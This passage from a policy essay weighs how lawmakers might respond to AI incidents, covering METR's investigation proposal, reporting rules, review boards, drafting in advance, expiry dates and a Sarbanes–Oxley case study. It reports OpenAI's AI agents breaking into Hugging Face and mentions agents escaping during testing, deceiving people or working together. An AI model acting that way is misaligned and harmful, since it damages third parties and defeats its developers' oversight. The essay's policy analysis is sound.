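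No comparable body exists for AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, two experts quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. According to METR's report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their remit covered little beyond the week of the attack and excluded how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

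Existing reporting rules help only a little. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and the EU's deadlines for serious incidents range from two to 15 days. Governments therefore learn quickly that something happened, but the deadlines seldom leave enough time to establish why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that public databases usually lack sensitive evidence such as an agent's written reasoning. A draft of the EU's code of practice called for developers to provide a "root cause analysis" but didn't explain how to do one.

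### METR's proposal for AI incidents

METR published a more detailed proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission. It wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

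Investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries to publish the basic facts sooner. Investigators would not have to wait for another disaster, because METR's May 2026 report already documented 44 incidents at four companies.

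The proposal fits the July break-in well because part of the dispute was about training. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a law based only on the security failures would address only part of the problem, and legislators could not have learned that from the first week's news.

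But METR was asking companies for access, and a company can refuse or set narrow terms. Congressional committees can demand evidence. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, but few congressional staff could run the models and test the answers. Most people who could do so work for AI companies or for groups that depend on the companies' cooperation. A company facing a lawsuit like California's also has good reason to say as little as possible.

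The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, blamed Microsoft in 2024 for avoidable errors that had let Chinese hackers read officials' email. The board could not compel evidence and existed only by executive order. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were examining Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that members of both parties proposed a new board in November. A board created by statute would be harder to dismiss, but passing the statute still depends on a policy window.

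### Drafting for several kinds of incident

Legislators could have several proposals ready, since it is too late to write one from scratch once a window opens. One draft might deal with customers who misuse a closed model, another with agents that escape during testing, and others with stolen weights or harm from an open-weight model. After an incident, sponsors would choose the draft that best fitted the early evidence instead of having to adapt the only bill available.

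Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 suggests that drafting a law before an emergency saves time, but that the law may only partly suit the emergency that comes. The bill became law six days after ministers introduced it, partly because officials had earlier drafted one for an influenza pandemic. But ministers imposed lockdowns in England mainly under a public health law of 1984, and some of the new powers went unused.

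Even with more bills drafted in advance, politicians might still pick the most popular one. Drafters could make that a little harder by stating beforehand which incidents each bill is meant to address and which it would not prevent. A sponsor who then presented the bill as the answer to something else would have to explain the contradiction. Getting anyone to do the work is the harder problem, because a legislator gains little credit for a draft that may never be needed.

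### Temporary rules and expiry dates

Governments can also adopt temporary measures first and permanent ones after an inquiry, as the FAA roughly did with helicopters near Reagan National. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, recommends something similar for AI. Congress would immediately require developers to accept embedded independent reviewers while a bipartisan commission worked out what the government's role should be. Baird cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and September 11 as precedents. The September 11 example also shows that this process can be slow, since the law based on that commission's findings came more than three years after the attacks.

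Temporary rules tend to stay in force. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The National Security Agency used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That provision lapsed in 2015, after leaked documents had shown how the agency was using it, and Congress replaced it with a narrower version. The expiry date gave opponents an occasion to act on the leaked information, but an earlier deadline, before the leak, had changed much less.

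The form of the review also matters. British MPs voted every six months on the temporary parts of the Coronavirus Act, but they had to keep or reject them all together. Many members who disliked one power were not willing to abolish the rest to get rid of it.

### Sarbanes–Oxley as a test

Romano has made the fullest case for expiry dates, using the Sarbanes–Oxley Act as a main example. Congress passed the Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The Act created the audit oversight board, required company boards to have independent audit committees, and stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Section 404 required companies to report on their *internal controls* (the procedures that prevent theft and false accounts) and to pay an auditor to check the report.

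In *Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) argues against the Act's governance rules, such as the one on audit committees, partly by citing research that existed when Congress passed them. Romano reviewed studies of independent audit committees and reported that none had linked them to better company performance, by any measure the researchers used. That is a limited test, because Congress wanted honest accounts more than higher profits. But Romano also found little evidence that the rules reduced audit failures. The later complaint that the rules did not help banks withstand the 2008 financial crisis is weaker, since the Act was a response to accounting fraud.

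Romano proposes that a crisis law should end on a set date unless Congress passes it again. An independent panel of experts would review it against criteria written for that law, and Congress would have a timetable for responding. Agencies could also exempt some firms from a rule for a trial period to learn what happens without it.

According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor John Coffee objects that financial companies would capture the review, and that agencies correct bad rules over time anyway. Romano replies that the industry is divided and faces organised opponents such as pension funds and unions, and that capture would be easier to see in a public review than in quiet changes by an agency. She concedes that legislators dislike expiry dates because the dates hand control to a future Congress and imply that the legislators' work is flawed.

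Coates, a Harvard law professor who has also advised the audit board, defended the Act before a House subcommittee in June 2025, when the board's survival was in doubt. Coates argued that the board had replaced largely toothless self-regulation, and that section 404, which requires companies to disclose weak controls but not to fix them, was milder than critics say. Companies' corrections to past accounts rose at first, as auditors looked harder, and then fell. In a 2005 survey, 83% of finance chiefs at large companies said the Act had raised investors' confidence, though only 33% said it had reduced fraud.

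Some of this evidence is weak. The survey records opinions from people who had just spent a lot of money on compliance. Coates also notes that a record number of companies went public in 2021, so the Act didn't prevent a boom, but it may still have deterred some companies.

Coates and Srinivasan (2014) were more cautious in an earlier review, *SOX after Ten Years*. They assessed more than 120 studies and could not determine whether the Act had done more good than harm. The direct costs were substantial and fell most heavily on small companies. The benefits were much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many frauds would have happened without the Act.

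This is a serious problem for expiry dates, because a panel that reviewed the Act after five or ten years could not have shown whether it had worked or failed. The result would have depended on which side had the burden of proof, and an expiry date always puts that burden on those who want to keep the law.

The most expensive rule became cheaper even though it had no expiry date. In 2007 the audit board let auditors concentrate on the main risks, and most respondents to an official survey said the changes had cut costs by at least a quarter. Coates and Srinivasan credit Congress with giving the board the power to relax its requirements. But the smallest companies waited until 2010 for a permanent exemption, which fits Romano's view that Congress had to force revision on the regulators.

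On this evidence, one expiry date for the whole Act would have been a mistake. The audit board addressed an important cause of the scandals, the lack of independent checks on auditors. If the board had regularly faced abolition, audit firms would have had repeated chances to get rid of it, and inspectors would have been harder to recruit. The governance rules were better candidates for expiry, because the case for them was weaker from the start and ending them would not have dismantled an institution.

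Any law with an expiry date should also produce evidence for its own review. Coates and Srinivasan found that the most useful studies of section 404 made use of its applying to companies of different sizes at different times. They also describe a 2005 experiment in which the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended some limits on short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) for every third company on a list of 3,000. Legislators could phase in a rule in the same way for the thousands of businesses that use AI, but they could not learn much from an experiment on the handful of companies that build the most advanced models.

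### A timing example with invented numbers

Suppose a certain kind of AI incident happens once a month. A quick rule would take effect immediately and prevent one incident in five. An inquiry would lead to a better rule that, if it passed, would take effect after a year and prevent seven in ten. These numbers are invented, and the comparison covers five years.

The quick rule alone prevents 60 × 0.2 = 12 incidents. The better rule would be in force for only 48 months but would prevent 48 × 0.7 = 33.6. If there is a 50% chance that legislators are still interested after a year, waiting prevents 16.8 on average. Waiting prevents more incidents than the quick rule if the better rule's chance of passing is above about 36%.

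Legislators could also pass the quick rule and replace it later. The quick rule prevents 12 incidents, and replacing it would prevent another 48 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 24. The expected gain from replacement is those 24 incidents multiplied by the chance that it happens.

| Strategy | Chance that the better rule passes | Average number of incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0% | 12 |
| Wait for the inquiry | 50% | 16.8 |
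| Quick rule, then the better one; window stays open | 50% | 24 |
| Quick rule, then the better one; window nearly used up | 20% | 16.8 |
| Quick rule that prevents nothing, then the better one | 20% | 6.7 |

Passing a quick rule and then a better one is the best strategy if the first does not reduce the chance of the second. Even if the quick rule cuts that chance from 50% to 20%, acting twice does as well as waiting. But a rule that does not address the incident's cause at all prevents nothing in the meantime, so any loss of interest it causes makes things worse. Such a rule is worth passing only if it makes the better rule more likely, for example by creating an agency.

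An expiry date also carries a risk, because if the quick rule lapses after a year and the better rule has not passed, the public loses the quick rule's protection. When little time is left to pass the better rule, the expiry date would have to raise its chance of passing from 20% to about 43% before it did any good. A deadline might achieve that if a review is already under way and a draft is ready. Otherwise, it may only remove a weak rule without replacing it.

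The example treats all incidents as equally bad and ignores any harm the rules cause. If one of the first twelve incidents could be a catastrophe, early protection is worth much more, provided the quick rule protects against that kind of incident at all.
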